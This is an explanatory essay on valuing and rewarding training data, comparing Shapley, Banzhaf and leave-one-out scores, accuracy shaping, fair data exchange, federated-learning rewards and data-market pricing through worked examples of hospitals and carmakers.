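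The only direct way to check these scores is to retrain the model without some of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the results of 100 such runs, each of which gave GPT-2 further training on a random half of a text collection. Researchers add up the scores of the texts in each half to predict how well the model trained on it will perform, then compare the predicted ranking of the models with the real one. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library, uses 400 runs to check four methods and roughly reproduces the accuracy earlier papers reported for three of them.

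Both checks used a small model that had already completed its main training, so they are weak evidence about the data used to train a commercial chatbot. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant texts make the estimates less accurate, and that it helps to score individual tokens first and then combine those scores for each text. Redundancy matters for any plan to pay the writers of web text, which contains many near-copies.

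Some recent methods avoid training altogether. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes several, including one that prompts a language model to estimate what a gradient-based method would find. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses the model's own predictions to score examples, and uses the scores to find errors in training data and benchmarks. Such methods may be accurate enough for cleaning a dataset, where a few wrong decisions do little harm, but a contributor whose income depended on the score would have more reason to object to errors.

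The largest model in the main Data Shapley experiments appears to be Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained it further on small datasets of film reviews and similar texts in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* They say this matches the largest scale in related work on making Data Shapley efficient. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is more than a hundred times larger.

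### The choice of test and model

All these methods rely on a performance test that somebody has to choose. Suppose a regulator approves the hospitals' model only if its worth is at least 80, and an unapproved model is useless. Only pools with C and at least one of A and B pass. C's share of the Shapley value then rises from about a third to two thirds, and A and B get a sixth each, even though nobody's data has changed.

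Scores also depend on the mix of people in the test. Ghorbani and Zou trained a program to recognise gender from photographs, only 21 per cent of which showed women, and tested it on a set balanced by gender and skin tone. Every photograph with a negative score showed a man, and the highest-scoring fifth all showed women. When they removed the photographs with negative scores and gave more weight to those with high scores, accuracy rose from 84.1 to 91.5 per cent. A test made up mostly of men could have produced very different scores.

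In another experiment, on patients who return to hospital after treatment, racial minority groups got lower scores than other groups. This may be partly because they were smaller and supplied fewer records. Still, an operator who paid by these scores would pay such groups less, and might then find it harder to recruit the patients for whom the model most needs data.

Scores also depend on the type of model, so a health centre could lose much of its reward because an engineer chose a different one. Ghorbani and Zou used three common types to rank the 22 health centres for ten cancers. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.52 between two of the types and 0.32 between another pair. For one cancer, agreement was slightly negative.

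Contributors would therefore need to agree on a test and a model type in advance. They could avoid the test by using information gain, as Sim and colleagues do. Information gain measures how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters.

### Random variation and the alternatives to Shapley

Training starts from random parameter values and uses the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can differ slightly. This difference may be larger than the effect of one contributor's data.

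Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, calculated scores for 20 pictures, five of which had wrong labels, and repeated the calculation five times with different random starts. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so a picture's rank in one run was almost useless for predicting its rank in the next. Averaging over many runs would help, but it multiplies the computation needed. A hospital with several hundred recordings has a larger effect on the model than a single picture, so its score should be more stable.

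The noise is worst in large groups. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) found that, in datasets of 200 examples, adding a good example to a small group had a clearly different effect from adding a mislabelled one. In groups of more than 150, the effects were too similar to tell apart. The ordinary Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so the uninformative large groups count as much as the small ones.

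Beta Shapley lets the user choose how much weight to give small and large groups by setting two parameters, α and β. It drops the efficiency condition, so the scores need not add up to the worth of the model. When both parameters are 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley value, and as β increases it approaches leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou got some of their best results with α at 16 and β at 1, which puts most of the weight on small groups. They tested how well the scores identified wrong labels in 15 datasets, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds all the errors and raises no false alarms. Beta Shapley averaged 0.458, the ordinary Shapley value 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178.

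Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight. Its formula is

Banzhafᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

A contributor's Banzhaf value is the average worth of the groups that include the contributor, minus the average worth of those that don't. For Hospital A, that is (60 + 62 + 85 + 86)/4 − (0 + 60 + 40 + 85)/4 = 27. One badly measured group can't distort the score much, and each trained model helps estimate every contributor's score. In the experiment with 20 pictures, the correlation between runs rose to 0.856.

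Stable scores are not always more useful. Wang and Jia used scores from several methods to set how often a model trained on each example. The Banzhaf value gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets. But it was the best at finding wrong labels on only six, and on some of the others the ordinary Shapley value did much better.

For the three hospitals, the methods give these results:

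| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, as a share of 86 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 86 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Shapley | 28.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 86 |
| Banzhaf | 27 | 27 | 28.5 | 82.5 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 16, β = 1) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 38.3 | 149.9 |

Beta Shapley puts A and B far ahead of C because it mostly reflects what each hospital's data is worth alone. That emphasis suits a search for wrong labels, since a wrong label does harm in almost any group. It divides credit poorly between hospitals with overlapping data, because A and B would both receive large rewards for the same information. An operator with a fixed budget would also have to rescale any scores that don't add up to the total.

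### Choosing which data to keep

An operator who can afford only some of the data can end up with a poor model by keeping the contributors with the highest scores. With the Shapley values above, an operator who could afford data from two hospitals would keep C and either A or B, and get a model worth 85. But if C's data alone were worth 30 instead of 40, with everything else unchanged, A and B would score 29.8 each and C 26.3. The operator would then keep A and B and get a model worth only 62, the worst of the three possible pairs.

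Experiments have had similar results. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random unless the worth of a group depends on its members in certain simple ways. Tian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much information the scores leave out. For 22 health centres, the calculation reduces about 4.2 million possible results to 22 numbers, and these cannot show which centres duplicate each other. The highest scores may therefore all belong to near-copies or to examples of a single kind.

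Data Shapley works better when data quality varies greatly, because mislabelled examples lower accuracy in almost every group they are added to. This helps explain Ghorbani and Zou's encouraging early results, since several of their experiments used deliberately corrupted or poor-quality data.

Tian and colleagues propose calculating a separate Shapley value for each test case. Their method, NASH, then adds examples to the dataset one at a time, favoring those that help with cases the chosen data doesn't yet cover well. In the hospitals' case, after choosing A, the operator would see that B helps with the same children and C with different ones. NASH did better than ordinary Data Shapley in all their main experiments. It adds little work, since choosing 10,000 examples from 20,000 took under a minute once the scores were available. But NASH only selects data, so someone would still have to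 decide how to divide the reward among the chosen contributors.

Scores from past training may also be a poor guide to future training, because the examples with the most influence so far are not necessarily the best ones to use next (*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026).

### Fair credit and the incentive to supply more data

Ghorbani and Zou say they do not propose paying people exactly according to their Shapley values. One reason for caution is that the scores do not include the cost of producing the data, so a division of credit that seems fair can encourage the wrong decisions.

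Suppose each point of worth brings in $1,000, each hospital must spend $10,000 to make its recordings, and the operator pays $1,000 for every Shapley point. The total after costs is highest, at $65,000, when only A and C make recordings. But B would receive about $28,200 for making its own, so it joins. The model improves by one point, and the total after costs falls to $56,000. The other 27.2 of B's 28.2 points come from lower scores for A and C. In their analysis of Shapley rewards, Alkarmi and colleagues found a similar tendency to collect too much data.

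The same rule can also lead to too little data. Suppose two hospitals' recordings are useless separately but worth 86 points together. Each hospital is credited with 43 points and paid $43,000. If making the recordings costs one hospital $5,000 and the other $50,000, the project would make a $31,000 profit, but the second hospital would refuse because it would lose money.

Paying leave-one-out values would give better incentives in both cases. In the first case, B would earn only $1,000 by joining A and C, so it would stay out. In the second, each hospital would be offered $86,000 and both would take part, but the operator would owe $172,000 for a model that brings in $86,000. An operator who pays out of the model's earnings can't afford this. The Shapley value avoids the problem, but only by tying a contributor's reward less closely to what its data adds.

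That link becomes weaker in large pools. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied what happens to one contributor's score as others join. They found that it approaches

(nᵢ cᵢ / n̄) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

where I is the number of contributors, nᵢ is the size of i's dataset, n̄ is the average size, and cᵢ measures how far i's data differs from everyone else's in a way that helps the model. When a pool grows from 10 to 1,000 contributors, this falls to about one thirty-eighth of its earlier level, though i's data stays the same. In the larger pool it is still about seven and a half times what the data adds to everyone else's, because most of the score reflects small groups that never actually trained a model.

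The formula assumes that a model's quality depends on the mix of its data, not the amount. This is more plausible for very large pools than for three hospitals. When the assumption holds, contributors with unusual and useful data score highest, and doubling a dataset doubles its score. A hospital could therefore have a strong reason to make more recordings even when the pool hardly needs them.

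## Rewards in kind: better models or more data for larger contributions

The three hospitals' pool may have no money to pay contributors. Hakim and colleagues point out that the law may stop hospitals from selling patients' records, and that ethical norms and funding rules often stop researchers from selling their data. Charging members a fee would not help much, because a hospital with valuable recordings may be unable to afford it. The pool can instead give larger contributors a better model or more of the other members' data.

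If the operator has $86,000 to divide, every dollar that goes to Hospital A leaves less for B and C. A model costs nothing to copy, so all three hospitals can have the best one, and the rewards need not add up to a fixed total. But to reward B less than C, the operator has to give B a worse model, even though a better one would cost no more to provide. Rewards in kind are also useful only to contributors who want the model or the data, so they suit hospitals and carmakers better than novelists.

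### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed accuracy shaping as a remedy for the free-riding that they predict under free sharing. The operator announces in advance how accurate a model each participant will receive for a given contribution. The reward curve has three parts:

| Contribution (m) | Accuracy of the model received |
|---|---|
| Up to m* | a(m), the accuracy that the participant's own data would give |
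| Between m* and m_max | a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*) |
| m_max or more | The accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data |

Here m* is the amount of data the participant would collect alone, c is its cost per data point, and ε is a tiny bonus. The participant needs no encouragement to collect the first m* data points. Beyond that, the accuracy gained from its own data would no longer justify the cost, so the operator adds just enough accuracy to make each further data point worthwhile. The curve stops rising this way at m_max, where the participant has the best model the pool can provide.

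For the ten carmakers, a recording costs $10 and a perfect model is worth $10 million to each. The table shows what one carmaker gets if the other nine each supply 26,084 recordings.

| Recordings supplied | Accuracy received | Cost | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model | $0 | $0 |
| 5,000 | 92.2% | $50,000 | $9.17 million |
| 10,000 | 93.0% | $100,000 | $9.20 million |
| 18,000 | 93.8% | $180,000 | Just over $9.20 million |
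| 26,084 | 94.6% | $260,840 | Just over $9.20 million |
| 40,000 | 94.6% | $400,000 | $9.06 million |

Between 10,000 and 26,084 recordings, each additional recording brings the carmaker slightly more than $10 worth of accuracy, so it keeps adding them. It stops at 26,084 because another recording would improve the pooled model by only about eight cents' worth. All ten carmakers make the same calculation, so the pool grows to about 261,000 recordings, compared with 10,000 under free sharing.

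At this equilibrium every carmaker receives the full model, so the operator never has to weaken one. But carmakers must still believe its threat to give free-riders a worse model. Once the recordings exist, carrying out that threat benefits nobody, so the operator might give a free-rider the full model anyway. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the operator always carries out the threat.

Accuracy shaping can also start projects that nobody would begin alone. In the earlier example of three hospitals, where each recording costs $1,000, each hospital would contribute about 667 recordings, for a total of about 2,000. As under the hundred-recording rule, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, but Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the operator could prevent it by promising to collect some data itself.

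### Whether to collect as much data as possible

Despite the much larger pool, the carmakers are no better off than if each had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds for every participant when the operator knows all the costs. The whole gain from cooperation goes into collecting extra data, which benefits the people who use the finished model. The researchers argue that collecting the most data probably serves society best in the long run, even if free access is better in the short run.

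The carmakers would do best with a total of about 46,400 recordings, far fewer than 261,000. That would give them 94.1 per cent accuracy. The other 214,000 recordings cost $2.1 million and add half a percentage point, worth about $0.5 million to the ten companies together. The larger pool is better for society only if pedestrians and other outsiders value that half point at $1.6 million or more, about three times what the carmakers gain from it. That is quite possible for a car's safety system but less plausible for a model that recommends hotels.

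The three hospitals would do even worse. Each would spend $667,000 on a model worth $667,000, although all three would have gained a lot with only 237 recordings each. A participant that only breaks even has little reason to join, and a modest legal bill could deter it.

The operator could use the same threat to build a smaller pool. Suppose any carmaker that supplies 4,642 recordings gets the full model, and any that supplies fewer gets a model trained only on its own recordings. A carmaker that meets the target gains $9.36 million after costs, while one that falls short gains at most $9.20 million. It is therefore an equilibrium for all ten to meet the target, which produces about 46,400 recordings, the total that suits them best. Tying the reward to the contribution stops free-riding whether or not the operator tries to collect as much data as possible.

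### Hidden costs

The operator needs to know each participant's costs to set the reward curve. Karimireddy and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable for driving data, since anyone can estimate what a journey costs. For other data, the collection method may be a trade secret, which could make costs harder to estimate.

Suppose one carmaker pretends its recordings cost $20 each. The operator then expects fewer recordings from it and offers more accuracy for each one. If the other carmakers still supply 26,084 each, the first gets the full model by contributing about 16,900 recordings and ends up about $91,000 better off.

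Karimireddy and colleagues designed another curve for cases where the operator knows only that each participant's cost is either high or low, and how likely each is. It makes lying about costs unprofitable by giving participants that report high costs a model trained on only part of the data. A participant with low costs may also keep some of the gain from cooperation, because otherwise it would do better by lying. The pool ends up with less data than if the operator knew the costs, and honest participants with high costs receive a worse model than the operator could have given them.

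### Model rewards and information gain

Sim and colleagues ask how good a model each participant deserves for the data it already has. They measure the worth of that data by information gain, which needs no agreed test:

information gain = H(θ) − H(θ given the data)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Before training, many parameter values are plausible, and data rules some of them out. In a simple case with one unknown parameter and a bell-shaped spread of plausible values, data that halves the width of that spread provides one bit of information. More data never lowers the expected information gain, and under their assumptions a contributor's data adds less to a large pool than to a small one.

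One scheme sets several conditions for the rewards. Nobody can receive a better model than the pooled data allows, at least one participant must receive the best model, and nobody may receive a worse model than they could have trained alone. To be fair, the rule must also meet the Shapley value's conditions on useless data and equal contributions. If one hospital's data adds at least as much as another's to every group and more to some, the first hospital must receive a better model. A hospital that improves its own data must also receive a better model, unless it already has the best one. Ideally, no group of participants could all get better models by leaving to work together, and the total value of the models would be as high as possible.

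No rule can fully meet all these conditions at once, so Sim and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable setting, ρ:

rᵢ = v_N × (φᵢ/φ_max)^ρ

Here rᵢ is the worth of the model that participant i receives, v_N is the worth of the model trained on all the data, φᵢ is i's Shapley value, and φ_max is the highest Shapley value in the pool. The participant with the highest Shapley value always gets the full model. When ρ is 1, the other rewards are proportional to the Shapley values. Lowering ρ brings them closer to the worth of the full model, and when ρ is 0 everyone gets the full model.

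In the earlier example of overlapping data, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 28.2, 28.2 and 29.7. If the scores from 0 to 100 in that example stand in for information gain, the rule gives these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained alone | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Reward with ρ = 1 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 86 |
| Reward with ρ = 0.5 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 86 |
| Reward with ρ = 0 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

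All three hospitals do much better than they would alone. No group of them would want to leave, because A and B together could build only a model worth 62, and C already has the best model.

When data overlaps heavily, proportional rewards can give a participant a worse model than it could have trained alone. Sim and colleagues give an example in which two participants' data is worth 7 and 5 separately but only 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so with ρ at 1 the second participant gets a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it could get alone. Lowering ρ to 0.92 raises its reward to 5.

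The rule can also make a hospital's model worse when another hospital's data gets better. Suppose C's recordings improve and add ten more points to every group. The full model's value rises to 96 and C's Shapley value rises to 39.7, while A's Shapley value stays the same. With ρ at 1, A's reward falls from 81.7 to 68.2. This breaks none of the fairness conditions, which protect a hospital that improves its own data, but A's doctors would find it hard to accept.

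Other formulas that seem fair give very different results. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) measure how much a contributor improves a model relative to the model's previous worth, but otherwise keep Sim and colleagues' scheme. They prove that their formula meets slightly weaker versions of the same fairness conditions. In the original example, with ρ at 1, it would give C the full 86 but A and B only 63.2, because it gives no credit to whoever joins first. A would therefore gain little more than three points from joining the pool.

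These rules also ignore when each participant joined. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proposes rewards that depend on joining time, so a hospital that joins late may receive less than an early member with equally valuable data. An operator may want to use such rewards to encourage the first members to join before the pool has proved useful.

### How to make a model slightly worse

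Once the operator has chosen the rewards, it has to produce models of the right quality. Sim and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the labels. Training each hospital's model on a subset of the pooled data would be harder, because the number of possible subsets is enormous and there may be none that gives exactly the right quality. For A's model, the operator would keep A's ultrasound measurements intact and change B's and C's by random amounts. With no noise, A gets the full model. As the noise increases, B's and C's data becomes less informative, until A's model is no better than one trained on A's data alone. A computer search finds the amount of noise that gives the chosen reward. Because A's own data stays clean, A cannot repair its model by retraining it on that data.

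Sim and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data divided among three participants. One had examples from the whole range of an important input, and each of the other two had examples from a different half. The first participant had the highest Shapley value (34.6, against 29.2 and 30.8), so it received the full model. With ρ at 1, the other two could have done better by leaving together, because their halves complemented each other. Lowering ρ removed their incentive to leave.

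Sim and colleagues also used records of 442 diabetes patients and data on California house prices, each divided among three participants in many different ways. Participants usually got better predictions than they could have had alone, but about 15 per cent of the time their predictions got worse. Information gain measures certainty about the model's parameters, and greater certainty does not always make predictions on new cases more accurate. They found that the scheme works best when the type of model is suitable and no participant can train a very good model alone.

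In a test with ten participants and ρ at 0.5, most received models that predicted almost as well as the best one. This was good for the participants, but it weakens the incentive to contribute, because a hospital loses little by contributing less if a model trained on noisy data is nearly as accurate. The learning curve is flatter in larger pools, so the operator would have to degrade the data more to make a noticeable difference.

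Another weakness of information gain is that dishonest participants can raise it by submitting the same data twice, as Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*.

### Swapping equal amounts of data

Hakim and colleagues propose a simpler rule, called fair exchange, in which participants swap data and each trains its own model. Every pair swaps equal amounts, up to the smaller of their two collections. If participant i has collected xᵢ data points, the total it can use is

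tᵢ = xᵢ + Σ min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other participants. If three hospitals have 300, 200 and 100 recordings, the first ends up with 600, the second with 500 and the third with 300.

This rule discourages free-riding because a participant that contributes less also receives less. If all ten carmakers have the same number of recordings, a carmaker that makes one fewer loses access to ten, its own and one from each of the other nine. It has no reason to cut back as long as ten more recordings are worth at least $10 to it. This holds until each carmaker has 4,642 recordings and can use about 46,400, the total the planner would choose.

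It is also an equilibrium for every carmaker to make the same number of recordings, anywhere between 1,000 and 4,642. If each has only 1,000, for example, a carmaker that makes more gets nothing in return, because the others have no more to swap. It can already use 10,000 recordings, so one more is worth slightly less than $10 to it, and it makes no more.

| | Free sharing | Accuracy shaping | Fair exchange (worst equilibrium) | Fair exchange (best equilibrium) |
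|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings per carmaker | One makes 10,000, nine make none | 26,084 | 1,000 | 4,642 |
| Total recordings | 10,000 | 260,840 | 10,000 | 46,416 |
| Accuracy for each | 93.0% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Total benefit after costs | $92.9 million | $92.0 million | $92.9 million | $93.6 million |

Even the worst equilibrium does as well as free sharing in total, and it divides the work equally.

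Hakim and colleagues prove that the equilibria form a lattice when ranked by how much data each participant can use, meaning that any two have a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both. One equilibrium therefore lets every participant use at least as much data as any other does, and every participant prefers it. This is because participants' choices reinforce each other. When others have more to swap, a participant can reach any given total by collecting less itself.

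The best equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other set of collection amounts under the exchange rule would make one participant better off without making another worse off. But a Pareto-optimal result can still waste data. Suppose one of the ten carmakers pays $80 per recording. Hakim and colleagues' method finds the best equilibrium by starting with the participant that would stop collecting first, fixing its amount, and repeating the calculation for the rest. The high-cost carmaker makes about 1,160 recordings and can use 11,600. The others make about 4,680 each and can use all 43,300 recordings. Giving the high-cost carmaker the remaining 31,700 would cost nothing, but it would have less reason to make its own if it expected to get them for free.

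A pool operator can ask participants for their costs and the value they place on data, work out the best equilibrium, and tell each how much to collect. If the operator can enforce this plan, each participant does best by reporting honestly when the others do. Without enforcement, a participant can sometimes gain by lying. In one of Hakim and colleagues' examples, data costs $1 per item, one firm gains $100 from having at least ten items, and another gains $20 from having at least eight. If both are honest, the operator tells the first to collect six and the second four. If the first firm claims that data is useless to it, the operator tells the second to collect eight. The first can then collect five, swap them for five more, and save $1. The operator can prevent this by refusing to let a firm swap more than the plan allows.

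Fair exchange requires participants to hand over records, so it does not solve the privacy problem that federated learning addresses. Some pairs may also refuse to swap or be legally barred from swapping. Hakim and colleagues could still calculate a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in such cases, but there may no longer be an equilibrium that everybody prefers. The rule also treats all data as equally useful. If A's and B's recordings are nearly interchangeable, swapping 300 for 300 helps neither of them much, while C, who contributes 150 unusual recordings, gets only 150 from each of the others.

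### Rewards in federated learning

*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts accuracy shaping so that participants can keep their raw data. Its mechanism, RealFM, also pays participants money for each data point they use beyond what they would have used alone. It allows participants to have different kinds of data and value accuracy differently. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that each percentage point of accuracy is worth the same, whereas Bornstein and colleagues argue that going from 98 to 99 per cent usually matters more than going from 48 to 49.

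Tests of RealFM used 16 simulated participants and two standard collections of small images. In some tests, participants contributed more than 10,000 times as much data as under a federated version of Karimireddy and colleagues' mechanism. *RealFM*, a shorter version of the paper, reported up to seven times as much.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how real organisations would respond, because the researchers calculated the contributions as the best choices for perfectly rational participants. The figures also depend heavily on the formula they suggest for the value of accuracy, 1/(1 − a)² − 1. Under this formula, going from 98 to 99 per cent is worth about 51,000 times as much as going from 48 to 49. A model with 93 per cent accuracy is worth 0.93 on Karimireddy and colleagues' scale and about 203 on this one, even with no extra data. A participant that valued accuracy this highly would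 collect much more data even if it worked alone. RealFM also requires participants to tell the operator their costs and how they value accuracy, so they have the same reason to lie as in the original mechanism.

Federated learning creates another difficulty for any plan to weaken models at the end. Because the server shares the current model in every round, a free-rider already has the good one by the last. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, therefore adjust the rewards during training. Each participant keeps its own version of the model, and the server improves it with updates from only some of the others. The share it receives is

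(pᵢ/p_ceil)^(1 − κ)

up to a maximum of 1. Here pᵢ is the participant's contribution, p_ceil is the contribution that earns everything, and κ sets how generous the server is. With 50 participants and κ at 0, one that contributes half the maximum gets updates from 25 of the other 49. With κ at 0.5, it gets updates from 35.

Participants with poor models send back poor updates, which also make the better models worse. Wu and colleagues solve this by sending each participant a good reference model in occasional, randomly chosen rounds, for example one per cent of them. They prove that everyone's model becomes as good as possible if training continues for long enough. Large contributors get there sooner, so the incentive works only if training ends, or participants leave, before the others catch up.

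Wu and colleagues simulated 50 participants in 29 settings with different data. In 24 of them, their method matched or beat the alternatives on the share of participants who got a model at least as accurate as one trained alone. In one test, which involved sorting pictures into 100 categories, a participant that contributed very little got a model that was 4.6 per cent accurate when κ was 0 and 19.2 per cent accurate when κ was 0.8. In a test that measured contribution by how often each participant took part in training, the method's models averaged 44 per cent accuracy, compared with 24 per cent for the best alternative.

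Wu and colleagues' method did worst when participants had very different data. When each had only three of ten kinds of pictures, just 46 per cent got a model as accurate as their own. The figure for the other methods was 2 per cent or less, but a hospital with unusual patients could still lose by joining. Because the simulated participants did not choose how much to contribute, the experiments show that the method can give larger contributors better models, but not that this would persuade anyone to contribute more.

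### Patients and small hospitals

The strongest objection to model rewards is that they can harm people who had no part in the agreement. With ρ at 1, Hospitals A and B use a model worth 81.7, although the operator could give them one worth 86 without giving anything up. Some of their patients may go without treatment because the weaker model missed a problem that the better one would have found, and nobody else gains from this. The harm is also uneven. The operator adds noise but leaves A's own data clean, so A's model probably remains good for the children A usually sees and gets worse for those who resemble C's patients.

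The defence of such rewards is that without them there might be no pool, and A would then have a model worth only 60. This argument is good if the promise of a better model brings in more data, but much weaker if the hospitals already have their recordings and would share them anyway. Accuracy shaping with known costs is easier to defend than Sim and colleagues' rule, because at its equilibrium everyone gets the best model. But if a hospital failed to contribute enough, the operator would have to either give that hospital's patients a worse model or break its promise to the other contributors. For medical models, a low ρ or a modest minimum contribution seems safer than fully proportional rewards.

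Hospitals with little data may have few patients, little money or a recently opened unit, and they often need outside help most. Accuracy shaping can particularly disadvantage contributors with little data. In the earlier case where each carmaker can make at most 3,000 recordings, free sharing raised everyone's accuracy from 91.3 to 93 per cent. The published reward curve would leave it at 91.3 per cent, because a participant gets no extra accuracy until it passes the 10,000 recordings that its costs would justify. Fair exchange would raise accuracy to 93.8 per cent, because each carmaker could supply 3,000 recordings and use 30,000. An operator could also lower the threshold for participants that have supplied all the data they can, but it would then have to check that they had no more to give.

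### Keeping the better model from free-riders

Contributors can copy a model as easily as the operator can. If C receives the full model and A a weaker one, C could give or sell A a copy. Two hospitals with differently weakened models might also cancel out some of the noise by combining their predictions. In fair exchange, a participant could pass on records it received from someone else. Contracts can forbid all this, but the operator may find it hard to detect. The risk is lower among competitors, because C then has a commercial reason to keep its better model to itself.

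The operator could keep the models on its own computers and let hospitals use them over the internet. A hospital could still send many ECGs to the better model and use the outputs as labels to train a copy, but the operator could limit the number of requests. The operator could also withdraw access from a member that stopped contributing. However, patients' ECGs would leave the hospital every time a doctor used the model, and B's lawyers would probably object to that.

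## Rewards in money: markets and prices for training data

A novelist has little use for a slightly better language model, and a company that makes ECG machines may have no recordings to swap for Hospital A's. Contributors and buyers like these need to trade data for money.

### Why data is hard to price

Copying data costs almost nothing, so the cost of another copy is little help in setting a price. An ordinary auction does not help much either. Advertisers bidding for a space on a website have to compete because only one can have it. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, point out that every bidder can have a copy of a dataset unless the seller limits the number of copies, and that limiting copies may reduce the seller's income.

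A dataset is worth different amounts to different buyers, partly because they already have different data. The same gain in accuracy may also be worth far more to a hedge fund than to a haulage firm. Buyers seldom know how much a dataset will help until they have trained a model on it.

### An auction for accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues avoid some of these problems by selling accuracy instead of data. In their example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand, and shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors. The company cannot tell which shops' counts would help, but it knows what a bad forecast costs. The market works as follows:

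1. The platform sets a price for accuracy before the buyer arrives.
2. The company submits its past demand figures and a bid, such as $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the platform uses the shops' data unchanged. If the bid is lower, the platform adds random noise or blanks out some of the data, and it does more damage the lower the bid.
4. The platform trains a model and gives the company only the predictions.
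5. The company pays according to how much accuracy it gained.
6. The platform divides the payment among the shops by Shapley value, with a correction for sellers who list copies, and updates the price for the next buyer.

The payment follows a rule that the economist Roger Myerson devised for auctions:

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

Here b is the bid and G(z) is the accuracy gain from a bid of z. Suppose the price is $1,000, undamaged data adds ten points of accuracy, and bids below the price add proportionally less. The table shows the results for a company that values each point at $600.

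| Bid per point | Points gained | Worth to the company | Payment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 4 | $2,400 | $800 | $1,600 |
| $600 | 6 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $800 | 8 | $4,800 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

The company does best by bidding what a point is worth to it. To choose the next price, the platform works out what each of many candidate prices would have earned from past buyers and favours those that would have earned more. Over many buyers, its average income approaches that of the best fixed price.

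Damaging the data is wasteful, since the company could have had all ten points at no extra cost to anyone. In this example it also earns less. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) describes a later version of the market, in which a buyer who bids at least a reserve price gets all the data and anyone else gets none. With a reserve price of $600, the company would pay $6,000 for ten points. Myerson proved that a single take-it-or-leave-it price earns the most when buyers differ only in how much they value the good. Agarwal and colleagues reply that data buyers also differ in which datasets help them. This supports pricing datasets separately more than it supports damaging them. Agarwal and colleagues use one price for all the data because finding the best separate prices would take far too much computation.

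The market largely avoids Arrow's paradox, because buyers never receive the data and pay only for the accuracy they gain. But a chatbot developer who wants the text itself could not use the market. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that sellers already have their data and don't mind sharing it, so the market doesn't help Hospital A decide whether to pay for another scan. It also doesn't account for a hedge fund that would pay extra to be the only buyer.

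### Why valuations make poor prices

Sellers who have costs may lie about them. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) study a market in which each seller reports its costs and the operator buys the mix of data with the greatest value after subtracting those costs. They show that paying sellers their leave-one-out or Shapley values gives them a reason to misreport their costs.

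Suppose Hospitals A and B sell recordings to a manufacturer. The resulting model is worth $900,000 × (1 − (1 − s)²), where s is the amount of data bought, as a share of what a perfect model would need. Providing a share w costs a hospital $900,000 × c × w², so each extra recording costs more than the last. The true value of c is 1 for both hospitals. The table shows what happens if A claims that its c is 2.

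| | A is honest | A doubles its reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data bought from A | 33% | 20% |
| Share of the data bought from B | 33% | 40% |
| Worth of the model | $800,000 | $756,000 |
| A's true cost | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| Leave-one-out payment to A | $125,000 | $81,000 |
| A's profit from that payment | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Total benefit after both hospitals' costs | $600,000 | $576,000 |

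When A exaggerates its cost, the operator buys more from B, so the model gets only a little worse. The payment to A falls by $44,000, but A's costs fall by $64,000. The leave-one-out payment does not account for the extra $44,000 that B now has to spend. Shapley payments also give A a reason to misreport, but A would gain about $400 by *understating* its cost by about 6 per cent.

Fan and colleagues recommend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which pays A for the improvement in the model plus whatever A's participation saves the other sellers. Without A, B would provide half the data at a cost of $225,000. If A joins and reports its cost honestly, B spends only $100,000. A therefore receives $125,000 for the better model and $125,000 for B's saving, which leaves a profit of $150,000 after its own costs. If A doubled its reported cost, its profit would fall to $126,000. A's profit under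 this rule always equals what its participation adds to the total benefit, so A has no reason to reduce that total by lying.

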